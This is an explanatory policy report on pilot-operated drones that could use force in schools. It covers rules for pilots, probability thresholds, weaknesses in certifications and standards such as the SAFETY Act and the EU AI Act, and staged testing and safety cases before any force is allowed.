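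Similar proposals have failed twice. In June 2022, about a week after the Uvalde shooting, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced that it would develop drones for schools. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes a design much like Mithril's. A teacher would press a panic button, and a remote pilot would fly a drone out of a ceiling housing. The drone would fire up to four Taser darts and could ram the attacker if the darts failed.

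Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced shock drones that the board had voted against developing a week earlier. They said that there were far less harmful alternatives, and they objected to installing AI surveillance in schools to guide the drones. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project and said that he had meant to start a conversation. A district should not count on a supplier's ethics board to restrain the company, since Axon was able to overrule its own reviewers within days. The resignations did not show that the drones would fail.

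On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work as well. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use one to deliver explosives, as Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. Only a few high-ranking officers could have approved using a robot this way. A week later, after protests, the supervisors voted to ban the practice and sent the question back to a committee.

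EFF points out that the ban did not cover drones or less-lethal force. It wants cities to ban both and to stop buying armed drones and robots. EFF argues that whether police arm their drones now depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on laws. A complete ban would prevent every mistaken use, but it would also give up whatever chance the drones had of stopping an attack like Parkland. That chance is unproven, so a district has good reason to wait for better evidence, but a district that goes ahead anyway needs rules.

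### Six rules for the pilot

A pilot should use force only against someone he can see attacking people or about to attack them with a weapon. This rules out force against fleeing students, in most false alarms, and against students who merely have a gun, since almost no student caught with a gun was about to open fire. The objection is that the pilot may have to watch an armed student until the student takes aim. The company already plans to talk to such a student first, so the rule would change its plans little. The rule would not have protected Hurley from a quick judgment, because he was holding a rifle. The pilot therefore also needs a live list of the armed officers and staff in the building, and a way to ask the police whether the person on the screen is one of them.

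Someone other than the pilot should authorize force, and the district should know that person's name. The pilot is busy flying and may fix on the first suspicious figure he sees. A second person can check the description from witnesses and has to answer for the decision afterward. In a shooting, though, several people could die while the pilot waits for permission, and a resource officer running toward gunfire can't study a video feed. The district could station a sworn officer in the control room to approve force against one identified person. That approval should not extend to anyone else, and the pilot should have to identify the person again if the drone loses sight of him.

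The pilot should give a warning before using force unless someone is shooting. A warning takes a few seconds and helps the pilot judge the threat, because a frightened student will often show empty hands. But failure to obey is weak evidence of guilt, because a student may be deaf, may not understand English or may not be able to make out the words over a siren. The warning should be short and ask for something visible, such as "Stop and show your hands."

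The pilot should choose the mildest step that is likely to work. A siren might be enough for a student who is holding a gun and hesitating, but it would be a poor choice against one who is firing into a classroom. Which step is mildest depends on the situation. Pepper can affect everyone in a hallway, while ramming hits one person much harder. If an attacker stands among other students, ramming may endanger fewer people, provided that the drone hits the right person. The district should therefore decide in advance how to rank the steps for crowded and empty hallways.

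Force should stop as soon as the evidence weakens. An empty hand, a surrender, a report of shots from another wing or an order from the police should each be enough. An attacker might pretend to surrender, but the drone can stop using force and still hover a few yards away while the police approach. The rule needs to be explicit because people who have committed to a target tend to explain away contrary evidence.

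The drone should not use force if the connection fails. Community Impact reports that Marston said the link from Austin uses a private network, not the school's Wi-Fi or the open web. Yona, in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster*, writes that the drones get access to the school's cameras by connecting to its Wi-Fi. Both could be true if the flight controls and camera feeds use separate connections, and a district should ask about each.

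Signal delay matters as much as complete signal failure. At 60 miles per hour, a drone travels 44 feet in half a second, so a pilot with a half-second delay would be steering toward where the attacker used to be. The drone should slow down and land automatically when the delay passes a set limit. Someone could force it to land by jamming the signal, leaving the school to rely on locked doors and the police, as schools without drones do.

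### One hallway

Applying the threshold rule shows how little a pilot often knows. Suppose four teachers press their panic buttons within ten seconds, and two report bangs. The chance of a real attack is 80 percent, and if there is one, the chance that the attacker is in the hallway where the first drone arrives is 50 percent. About 30 people are running toward an exit. Before the pilot looks closely at any of them, the chance that a particular person is the attacker is 80 percent × 50 percent / 30, or 1.3 percent.

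One student, a tall boy in a hooded sweatshirt, has something dark in his hand. Many students are holding phones, so suppose this is only 6 times as likely if he is the attacker as if he isn't. But he is running with the crowd, which is a quarter as likely if he is the attacker. Together, these observations multiply the odds that he is the attacker by 1.5, bringing the probability to 2 percent.

In the earlier example, the threshold for less-lethal force during a shooting was 10 percent, or 53 percent if injuring a harmless person is given extra weight. The probability that the boy is a threat is below both, so the pilot should follow him at a distance, tell him to stop and show his hands, and look at the others.

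Now the boy stops at a classroom door and raises the object toward it. If an attacker is 100 times as likely to do this as a student, the chance that he is an attacker rises to 67 percent. That is above the higher threshold, so the officer in the control room may approve force. But a teacher or student trying to unlock the door and hide would look much the same. If the object looks more like keys in the next second of video, and that is 50 times as likely with a harmless person as with an attacker, the chance falls to 4 percent and the pilot must pull away.

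The source of the alarm matters as much as the video. If the only report were one teacher pressing a button, perhaps by accident or after hearing a locker slam, the chance of a real attack might be 5 percent instead of 80. The boy raising an object at the door would then have only an 11 percent chance of being the attacker, even though the video is the same. The control room should tell the pilot how many people have reported the attack and what they saw or heard.

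### If software replaced the pilot

AI does not operate the drones, which King says people find reassuring. Flying skill is no longer the obstacle to automating them. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), an autonomous drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in the sport from which the company recruits its pilots. Autonomy would also be cheaper than hiring more pilots, since five cannot cover thousands of schools or a wave of hoax calls on one morning.

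The harder task is choosing whom to hit. Suppose software flags 90 percent of people with drawn guns and 5 percent of harmless people, whose phones or umbrellas it mistakes for guns. In the hallway above, it would flag an average of 1.5 harmless people. The attacker has only a 40 percent chance of being there, so it would flag him 36 percent of the time. A flagged person would therefore have about a 19 percent chance of being the attacker. That is above the 10 percent threshold, so software following the formula alone would ram the student. With the extra weight on injuring a harmless person, it would hold back.

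One advantage of software is that the district would have to choose its threshold before the attack, and testers could run the same software through thousands of staged scenes. A pilot's threshold is in his head and may change with his mood. But software also repeats its mistakes, so if an update made it more likely to mistake a certain phone case for a gun, every school with the system would have the same fault on the same day.

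A drone controlled by software could keep flying if its connection failed or was jammed, but nobody could then call it off. Nor could anyone authorize each use of force, because the decision would, in effect, have been made when someone set the software's threshold. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in a 2014 report that police weapons that choose their own targets threaten the right to life and could leave nobody accountable. The legal test, based on what a reasonable officer would have done, would also be hard to apply because a court would have to decide whose judgment to examine.

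Software could do a narrower job with much less risk if it could only block force, never start it. It could block a pilot's command to ram when it detects no weapon, when the delay is too long, or when other people are in the path. If it blocked 80 percent of the pilot's mistaken attempts and 10 percent of his correct ones, a pilot who would otherwise hit two harmless people for every attacker would hit fewer than one harmless person for every two attackers. It would also stop the drone from hitting one in ten of the attackers it could have hit. A test with actors could measure both rates before a school relied on them.

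## What existing certificates and standards show

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) approved Omnilert's gun-detection software under the 2002 SAFETY Act in March 2025, seven months before the software flagged the bag of chips at Kenwood High School. Evolv's scanner had the same kind of approval when it missed the knife in Utica. DHS does not ordinarily test the products it approves, though some suppliers and state lawmakers treat its approval as a mark of quality. Neither this approval nor any of the other main certificates and standards shows a school how often an alert will be wrong.

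### What the SAFETY Act is for

Congress passed the act so that the threat of lawsuits after a terrorist attack would not keep companies from selling products that might prevent one. The act limits what victims can claim in court from an approved supplier. DHS's *FAQs* describe two levels of approval and a preliminary one for products still being tested.

| Level | What the supplier must show | Length | Examples |
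|---|---|---|---|
| Trial designation | The product is promising but needs more testing or a trial deployment | Usually up to 3 years | VOLT AI, ROC Watch, Sound Logics |
| Designation | The product was effective in operational tests or earlier use | Usually 5 years | Evolv Express, Omnilert, ZeroEyes |
| Certification | The product also performs as intended, meets the supplier's own specifications and is safe | Varies | Open to any designated product |

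VOLT AI's trial status runs until July 2028, according to DHS's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*. It is meant to let the company collect the evidence it needs for a full designation, though schools already pay for the software.

### What DHS examines

The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, gives DHS seven criteria for a designation. Four concern the need for legal protection and whether the product is ready to sell. For example, DHS considers whether the supplier would probably keep the product off the market without protection. The other three concern whether the product works, and one of those is "Prior United States Government use or demonstrated substantial utility and effectiveness." A federal agency's earlier use of a product can therefore count in place of a demonstration. None of the criteria sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum number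 of false alarms.

Suppliers provide the evidence for their own products. DHS's *SAFETY Act Application Kit* invites them to submit internal or outside tests, case studies, incident reports and customer feedback. It says DHS "will not ordinarily conduct tests" or compare a product directly with similar ones. DHS's *FAQs* say the department doesn't accept samples and has adopted no standards for judging applications. DHS regulations let the department consider whether a product is substantially equivalent to one it has already designated, so a new gun detector could benefit from an older one's designation.

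Certification also requires the supplier to analyze the product's hazards, including those to bystanders and those that a false alarm could cause. The form for an ordinary designation does not require this analysis. For camera software, a serious analysis would have to cover incidents like the one at Kenwood. However, the certification instructions list false positive and false negative rates only as examples of evidence a supplier could include.

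The kit is old, but DHS said in its 2024 *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* that it was not changing the information it collects. It expected about 130 applications for designation a year, each taking the supplier about 80 hours. Staff make a recommendation, and the Under Secretary for Science and Technology decides.

DHS does not require human review of alerts either. Its *Approved Technologies* says people trained by Omnilert verify that company's alerts. Yet in May 2026 DHS designated Evolv eXpedite, an X-ray machine whose software screens bags "without operator interpretation" (*Designations*). A guard would presumably still open a flagged bag, but nobody would look at the image of a bag the software had cleared.

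On September 28, 2026, DHS renewed its approval of the Evolv Express until March 2032. The public entry describes it as a walk-through metal detector and lists no tests. An entry from the same day, for vehicle barriers made by Delta Scientific, reports that all the protected models passed crash tests under standards from the State Department or ASTM International, a standards organization. Under the ASTM standard, a rating of M50-P1 means that a 15,000-pound truck hit the barrier at 50 miles per hour and got no more than about three feet past it. A buyer can use that rating to decide whether the barrier is strong enough, but Evolv's entry has nothing that would help a school judge the detector in the same way.

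DHS renewed the approval less than two years after the FTC alleged that the scanner was unreliable at average settings. DHS may have seen good new test data before renewing it, but the public can't tell because DHS keeps applications confidential.

### Is it only paperwork?

David Riedman, who founded the K-12 School Shooting Database, calls the process "self-certification paperwork" that involves no federal testing. In *Why AI fails with image classification and computer vision*, he also objects that states write the approval into their school funding rules.

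DHS documents support his point about testing. But the process is better described as a federal review of the supplier's own evidence than as "self-certification," which is too harsh because a supplier cannot approve itself. The department's experts review the application and can contact customers, and missing test information can lead to a denial. Applicants must also swear before a notary that the information is true.

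Such a review can catch a claim that has no evidence, but it is much less likely to catch a test that the supplier designed to be easy or results that the supplier left out. For example, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security's report on the Evolv scanner had a private version and a more flattering public version. A reviewer who received only the public version would have missed the report's most important numbers.

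### How suppliers and states use the approval

DHS tells suppliers that neither designation nor certification is an endorsement. ZeroEyes' *What Should You Expect From Our Gun Detection Technology?* nevertheless calls the company's designation "the best validation metric in the industry." It also argues that taxpayers should not subsidize products that can't meet "these standards," although DHS has adopted no such standards.

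Dave McWhorter, a consultant who helped ZeroEyes get its designation, had been a deputy project leader on the SAFETY Act program. He said "rigorous testing" had measured the product's reliability, according to Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*. The company or its customers may have done such testing, but a school should ask to see the results.

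Omnilert's announcement described the SAFETY Act as one of the highest levels of accreditation that DHS offers (SecurityInfoWatch's *Omnilert's AI gun detection receives full SAFETY Act designation* (2025)). Evolv has been more careful since its settlement with the FTC, writing that the designation "may provide certain liability protections" (Evolv Technology's *Evolv eXpedite™ Achieves SAFETY Act Designation* (2026)). DHS adds to the confusion by including Omnilert's designation in a web page list of "approved technology certifications."

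Designation matters more when a state makes it a condition of funding. A bill in the Kansas Legislature would require firearm detection software to be "fully designated" under the act. VOLT AI has only trial status, so it would not qualify however well it performed. Carpenter (2024) reported that ZeroEyes had hired lobbyists in Kansas and more than a dozen other states in 2024 to promote bills whose restrictions would make it harder for rivals to bid.

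One Kansas proposal that year required a supplier to have its product in at least 30 states. Jason Stoddard, the Charles County safety director, called it "probably the most egregious thing that I have ever read" in legislation (Fortune (2024)). Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the $5 million for the program, objecting in her veto message, published by the Kansas Secretary of State, that the terms would turn a school safety grant into a no-bid contract. Missouri's governor vetoed a similar $2.5 million program (ABC News, *Missouri governor vetoes school safety initiative to fund gun-detection surveillance systems*).

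Kansas has since created a $10 million program that gives each district up to $500,000 (Kansas Attorney General, *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program*). Salina Post (2026) reported that the attorney general's office opened applications in January 2026 and uses ZeroEyes' product.

Requiring a designation keeps out companies that have no documentation or insurance. But a state that wants accurate detectors would do better to require a detection rate and a false alarm count from a test the supplier did not control.

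### The metal detector standard

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Justice Department, has a 2003 standard for walk-through metal detectors that includes tests with weapons. NIJ Standard 0601.02 sorts objects into large ones such as handguns, medium ones such as knives, and small ones such as handcuff keys. A tester moves sample objects through the arch at set positions, angles and speeds and records whether the alarm sounds. Other tests check whether nearby metal or electrical equipment disturbs the detector.

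A pass means a particular model, at a particular setting, detected those objects in a laboratory. NIJ certifies body armor but not metal detectors, so a label that claims compliance usually reflects tests by the manufacturer or a laboratory it paid.

The standard also dates from 2003, eight years before the first Chromebook. Its tests do not include a pistol carried in a backpack full of binders, and they do not measure how many students would set off the alarm on a school morning. A detector sensitive enough to find a handcuff key will also react to many key rings, so a buyer needs to know which size class the detector passed and whether the school will use the same sensitivity setting.

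The newer scanners rely on the same physics, so a tester could send the same sample weapons through them, first alone and then in bags with a laptop. A district choosing between a metal detector and an Evolv scanner could ask both suppliers for those results.

### Independent tests, and who publishes them

The spectator sports center at the University of Southern Mississippi ran the best-known outside test of a new scanner. The scanner missed large knives in 42 percent of walk-throughs, but there were only 24, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 63 percent. Even the low end would worry a school that bought the scanner to stop knives.

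The 2024 order bars Evolv from misrepresenting test results, but it does not require Evolv or anyone else to publish them. A district that commissions a test should write publication terms into the contract before testing begins. The contract could give the supplier two weeks to comment and add a reply, but no power to delete anything. The report should list every attempt, the sensitivity setting, and who chose the weapons.

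Camera software has had even less outside testing. In February 2026, Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detection works, in schools or anywhere else. A research team in Brazil went through about 10,500 papers on AI, security and weapons identification and found 13 on computer vision in schools and other public places. Academic researchers mostly test detectors they trained themselves, which schools cannot buy. Gunshot sensors had a more realistic trial in the live-fire test in Pittsburgh, but employees of the company that makes ShotSpotter wrote up the results.

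Two programs show that public testing of security software is possible, though neither covers gun detection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests face recognition software that companies submit, using images the companies have not seen, and publishes each company's error rates. The British government's i-LIDS program tested video software on hours of security footage, with tasks such as spotting an abandoned bag or a person approaching a fence, and scored both missed events and false alarms.

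A similar test for gun detection could be small. Suppose a state recorded 40 school cameras for a week, which is 280 camera-days, and ran every supplier's software on the footage. Software that flagged objects as often as Baltimore County's apparently does, once every 15 to 77 days per camera, would raise about 4 to 19 flags. If a supplier's software raised none, the state could be 95 percent confident that it averages less than one flag per camera every 93 days. The state could then measure the detection rate by running the software, at the same setting, on staged clips with replica guns. It would have to keep the footage secret to protect the students in it and to stop suppliers from training on it.

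### Standards for robots and drones

The standards for robots and drones mostly aim to prevent accidents. UL 3300, a standard for service and education robots from the American product safety organization UL, deals with hazards such as fire, electric shock and collisions. UL's drone standard, UL 3030, covers the electrical system, including the battery and charger. A drone that meets it could still hit the wrong student, because the standard doesn't cover where the pilot steers.

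The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for personal care robots, excludes flying robots, robots faster than 20 kilometers (12 miles) per hour, and robots for military or "public force" use. The school drones are excluded on at least the first two grounds.

ISO's rules for industrial robots that share a workspace with people limit how hard a robot may touch someone. For the chest, the 2016 version allows about 31 pounds of force in a sustained contact and twice that in a brief one. A two-pound drone that hits someone at 60 miles per hour and stops within a hundredth of a second exerts an average of about 550 pounds, nearly nine times the limit for a brief contact. The limits are meant for accidental contact with workers, so they do not determine how much force is justified against a gunman, but they give some idea of what would happen to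 a student if a drone rammed them by mistake.

ASTM F3389 is a method for measuring how badly a small drone could injure someone it hits, and it was written with accidental crashes in mind. A district could ask Mithril Defense for F3389 results at the speeds the company's pilots use. NIST has developed tests for emergency-response drones in which a pilot flies around a stand of buckets and tries to read a target at the bottom of each one. Each target is visible only from the right position, so the score measures the pilot's control and the camera's sharpness, but not whether the pilot can tell a gun from a phone or an attacker from a student running away.

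No standard from UL, ISO, ASTM or NIST appears to address when a person or a machine may decide to use force on someone.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for uses it classes as high-risk. Most of these uses appear in a list that does not mention weapon detection. The table applies the list to the systems a school or station might buy.

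| System | Status under the act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, camera software or gunshot detector that alerts staff | Probably not high-risk | It recognizes objects or sounds, and the list has no entry for that |
| The same software, if it dispatches police or ranks their calls | Arguably high-risk | The list includes AI used to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities |
| Cameras that identify people by their faces | High-risk, and largely banned for live police use in public places | Remote biometric identification |
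| Software that infers students' emotions from faces or voices | Banned except for medical or safety reasons, and otherwise high-risk | Emotion recognition in education |
| Drone steered by a pilot without AI | Outside the act | There is no AI system |
| Software that chooses whom a drone should hit | Unclear | The list has no entry for force, though it includes some police tools that assess a person's risk of offending |

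The last row shows the strangest result, since a program that grades exams is on the high-risk list while one that aimed pepper gel at a student might not be. Other European law on weapons, policing and human rights would still restrict the pepper-gel program, and the Commission can add uses to the list.

The EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The act sets no minimum accuracy, so a supplier could declare a poor false positive rate and argue that it was appropriate for the purpose. For most of the high-risk uses the act lists, the supplier assesses its own compliance. An outside body has to take part only for some biometric systems, mainly where the supplier has not followed official European standards.

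The rules on human review are stronger. The system's design must let its overseers reject its output and must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which the radiologists showed. With face identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is important because the flight-task volunteers who worked in pairs made as many errors as those who worked alone. Organizations that use a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it, and public bodies must assess its effect on people's rights before first using it.

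These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as some machines. On that timetable, none of these systems has to meet the high-risk duties in December 2026. A supplier that relies on the later date should be able to show a buyer the amending law, since without it the original date would stand. The bans have applied since February 2025.

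Even in 2027, the act will generally cover systems already on the market only after their design changes significantly, although suppliers to public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Four questions for each regime

| Regime | Does it measure the detection rate? | Does it measure false alarms in real use? | Does it examine human review? | Does it govern the decision to use force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
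| SAFETY Act designation | No, DHS reviews the supplier's evidence | No | Only if the supplier includes it in the product | No |
| SAFETY Act certification | No, DHS reviews the supplier's evidence | No, but the supplier must analyze the hazards of a false alarm | Only if the supplier includes it in the product | No |
| NIJ metal detector standard | Yes, for sample objects in a laboratory | No | No | No |
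| Spectator sports center's test of Evolv | Yes, in a small number of walk-throughs | No, it was a staged exercise | Not in ordinary use | No |
| UL, ISO and ASTM robot and drone standards | No | No | No | No, they mostly address accidents |
| NIST drone tests | No, they measure flying and camera sharpness | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The supplier must declare accuracy, with no minimum | The supplier must monitor the system after sale, with no maximum | Yes, by requiring trained people who can overrule the system | No specific rule |

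## Testing a system before it may use force

No certificate covers the decision to use force, so a state or district that wants to allow it has to arrange its own tests. Demonstrations are a poor substitute for those tests. By early 2026, Mithril Defense had demonstrated its drones 25 times, The Texas Tribune reported. At Champion High School in Boerne, Texas, the drones flew through the halls during winter break, looking for a pretend attacker and carrying medical supplies to actors playing the injured. At Deltona High School in May, they circled a plastic dummy until an officer tackled it, according to Central Florida Public Media. Both exercises had an attacker to find, so neither tested whether a pilot would hold back when there was none.

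### Four stages

Testing should start where a mistake harms nobody and move closer to real use only when the system passes. British police adopted the Taser in steps like these. Five forces began a trial in 2003 in which only firearms officers carried it, firearms officers elsewhere got it the next year, and in 2007 ten forces tried giving it to other specially trained officers. For a system that can use force in a school, the steps could be:

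| Stage | What happens | Pass mark | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation weapons and look-alikes | Actors carry replica guns and harmless objects past the cameras | 59 of 59 replicas found for each type of gun, and none of 300 look-alikes confirmed as a gun | The supplier changes the software or settings partway through |
| Silent running | The control room gets every alarm, but the drones stay in their boxes | 540 school-days without a false alarm that would have launched a drone | A pilot would have used force on a harmless person |
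| Staged drills | Actors play attackers, students and staff, and many alarms are false | No wrongful use of force in 3,000 drills, and the right person identified in 59 of 59 attacks | One failure in a test of restraint |
| Limited use without force | The drones fly in real emergencies, only to send video and carry a pilot's voice | A school year at 30 schools in which no pilot asks to use force on a harmless person | A drone injures someone |

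The first stage tests the person or software that decides whether an object is a gun. For the school drones, that is the pilot, who should be tested on video from a moving drone. A pilot who passed would probably find at least 95 percent of guns and wrongly confirm fewer than 1 percent of look-alikes. The pilot's confirmation would then multiply the odds that the object is a gun by at least 95, compared with 18 for the hypothetical reviewer in the earlier examples.

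During silent running, lockdowns and calls to the police go ahead as usual. After every alarm, the pilots watch the school's cameras and write down whom, if anyone, they would have targeted. Thirty schools could complete 540 school-days in 18 days each. Three blocks of six days in different seasons would be better than 18 days in September, which would miss the school play, the track season and a costume day like the one on which a Florida school locked down over a clarinet. Camera alerts like Baltimore County's would fail the test, because at one alert per school every 9 to 45 days, they would produce roughly 12 to 60 false alarms over 540 school-days.

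Real alarms will be rare in the last stage too, so schools should also trigger practice launches without warning the control room. One a month at each of 30 schools gives 270 in a nine-month school year.

While the drones are being tested, they can't use force to protect students. This adds little risk in a two-year trial at 30 schools, where the chance of an active shooter incident at any of them is about 1 in 400. The risk would be greater if thousands of schools installed the drones first and tested them afterward.

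### How many trials are enough

Suppose pilots wrongly use force in 1 of every 1,000 drills. The chance that they complete n drills without a mistake is (1 − 1/1,000)^n, which is about 5 percent when n is 3,000. After 3,000 clean drills, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for any test without failures:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of clean trials

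The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the 20 comes from the 1-in-20 chance of error that 95 percent confidence allows. If all 25 of Mithril Defense's demonstrations had gone perfectly, the drones could still fail about 12 percent of the time.

Testers can tolerate a few failures if they run more trials.

| Claim | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
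| Finds at least 95% of weapons | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Confirms fewer than 1 in 100 look-alikes | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Wrongly uses force in fewer than 1 in 1,000 drills | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| Less than one false alarm per 180-day school year | 540 school-days | 854 school-days | 1,133 school-days |

They should choose the column before testing begins, because a supplier that can add trials after a failure gets a second chance to pass. The test in the first column also often fails good equipment. A detector that finds 99 percent of weapons would miss at least one in 59 attempts, and so fail, 45 percent of the time. With 181 attempts and four misses allowed, the same detector would pass 96 percent of the time, and a pass would support the same claim.

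Testers must also count every attempt at a test. A detector that finds 95 percent of weapons has a 5 percent chance of finding every weapon in a test of 59. If its supplier runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance of a perfect score rises to 39 percent.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If 3,000 drills repeated the same ten scenes, they would mostly measure how well the pilots remember those scenes. If five pilots split 3,000 drills evenly, each does 600, and 600 drills without an error support only the claim that a pilot's error rate is below 1 in 200. A newly hired pilot has no record and should have to complete a set of drills before going on duty.

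Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 is not very strict. At that rate, with the roughly 2,500 mistaken launches estimated earlier for every real active shooter incident, pilots would hit two or three harmless people per real incident. The true number should be lower, because few mistaken launches would be as confusing as a drill. If 1 in 20 were, pilots would hit about one harmless person for every eight real incidents.

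Showing a rate ten times lower would take 30,000 drills, which nobody is likely to stage. When a rate is too low to test with drills, a school has to rely on limits that make a mistake less likely or less harmful, such as a lower top speed or a second person's approval.

### Tests of restraint

The drills should mix attacks with harmless scenes, without telling the pilots which is coming. Otherwise, pilots could pass every test of restraint by never using force, or pass a test of speed by ramming the first person they saw. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) offers a way to score the drills by separating fixed rules, where one failure ends the evaluation, from results that testers weigh by how likely and how severe a failure is. Restraint should be a fixed rule, while testers can weigh a slow arrival against other results.

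| Scene | What the testers do | What the crew or drone must do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Cut the link while a drone is flying toward someone | Stop short and land automatically |
| Wrong floor plan | Swap two room numbers on the control room's map | Notice the mismatch, and use no force until a camera shows where the attacker is |
| Several panic buttons | Press eight buttons in two buildings within ten seconds, and raise an alarm at another school | Use no force on a guess, and tell the other school if no pilot is free |
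| Plain-clothes officer | Have an officer with a drawn gun run toward the noise | Keep clear and ask the police who it is |
| Student with a phone | Have an actor point a dark phone down a hallway while others run | Make no request to use force |
| Order to stop | Call off a strike that has already begun | Turn away without touching anyone |

WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reported that the drones' pilots are in Austin, more than 1,000 miles from the schools. That distance adds little delay, since a signal in optical fiber covers 1,000 miles and back in about 16 milliseconds, but processing the video and crossing busy networks can add much more. Testers should gradually slow the link to the drones as well as cut it, because a pilot may not notice a delay that grows.

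The pilots rely on detailed maps of each school, according to Blad. The floor plan test matters because schools renumber rooms and put up partitions, which can make those maps wrong. The Florida Department of Education's *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025) states that the drones also connect to each district's panic-alarm platform. One attack could therefore set off many alarms at once.

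A surge of requests has already overwhelmed another company's remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California regulators that this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number, the staff fell behind, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of them involved traffic lights.

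A test with only a few requests would not have revealed the problem. Testers at a school should keep adding alarms until the control room can no longer cope, so the district knows how many it can handle. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests, and a drone control room could do the same.

The plain-clothes test is realistic at Deltona, which has a sheriff's deputy and guardians, as Florida calls its trained armed school staff. In other drills, the attacker should wear the same kind of clothes as the officer, or pilots could pass by learning to tell them apart by what they wear. In the phone scene, actors of different races should make the same gestures in the same clothes, because in experiments people mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Black face. If 3,000 drills produced no errors, with Black actors playing the most suspicious-looking harmless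 person in half of them and white actors in the other half, the result would support an error rate below 1 in 500 for each group.

An order to stop may come too late even if the pilot is willing to obey it. A drone flying at 60 miles per hour covers 88 feet in a second. If the order takes a second to pass from the officer to the pilot and on to the drone, nobody can call off a strike that begins less than 88 feet away, and many hallways are no longer than that. At 20 miles per hour, the drone would cover 29 feet in that time. Testers should measure how far the drone travels between the order and a full stop, so that the district can set a speed limit for crowded hallways.

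### The safety case

Someone also has to explain why the test results justify allowing force. Makers of self-driving cars do something similar in a document called a safety case. Waymo (2025) describes it as a formal explanation of how a company decides that its system is safe enough for public roads, with supporting evidence. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, which are built around a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must keep monitoring the vehicles after release (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

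A safety case starts with one main claim. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends claiming the "absence of unreasonable risk" and stating what risk remains, so that nobody expects zero risk. For Deltona, the main claim might be that the drones pose no unreasonable risk to students and staff. One supporting claim would be that pilots wrongly use force in fewer than 1 in 1,000 confusing scenes, supported by 3,000 drills in which no pilot wrongly used force. The safety case would also list its assumptions, for example that real alarms are no harder than the drills and that the pilots on duty are the ones who took part in them.

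Parents or a court could then challenge the argument at its weakest point. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that a manufacturer's reasoning comes under scrutiny again in liability cases. The paper also says that collecting the documents that standards require is no longer enough to justify releasing an automated vehicle. Certificates alone would likewise not be enough for a school drone supplier to justify releasing its product.

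Safety cases are weak mainly because the people who write them usually want approval. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the plane was already safe. An outside audit helps only if it examines the right thing. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its safety case, which is different from measuring how well the cars drive.

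The draft UN rules on autonomous vehicles set no numerical performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and later monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

Approving a system without fixed pass marks makes some sense for self-driving cars, which encounter many different situations and produce new data every day. The rules also require them to drive at least as well as a competent human. A school drone will almost never encounter a real attacker, and there is no agreed measure of how well a competent person would do in its place. Its safety case should therefore include fixed pass marks, and the state should pay someone to argue against approval.

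### What a pass leaves open

Fifty-nine staged attacks can show that pilots find the right person, but even a perfect score would not show that the drones save lives. An actor in padding knows that nobody will really hurt him, so he may give up when a gunman would keep shooting.

Drills are also easier for the pilots than real alarms. The pilots know they are being tested and will probably be more careful. A real hallway may have a fire alarm ringing, smoke, and hundreds of people instead of 30 actors. The surprise launches in the fourth stage partly correct for this, because the crew has to treat each one as real until the school explains.

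A software update can make earlier test results invalid. If a supplier changes a gun detector, testers can run the recorded clips from the first two stages through the new version overnight. A new control screen or camera requires new drills with different scenes, because pilots would remember the old ones. A change to the flight software requires repeating at least the tests of lost connections and orders to stop.

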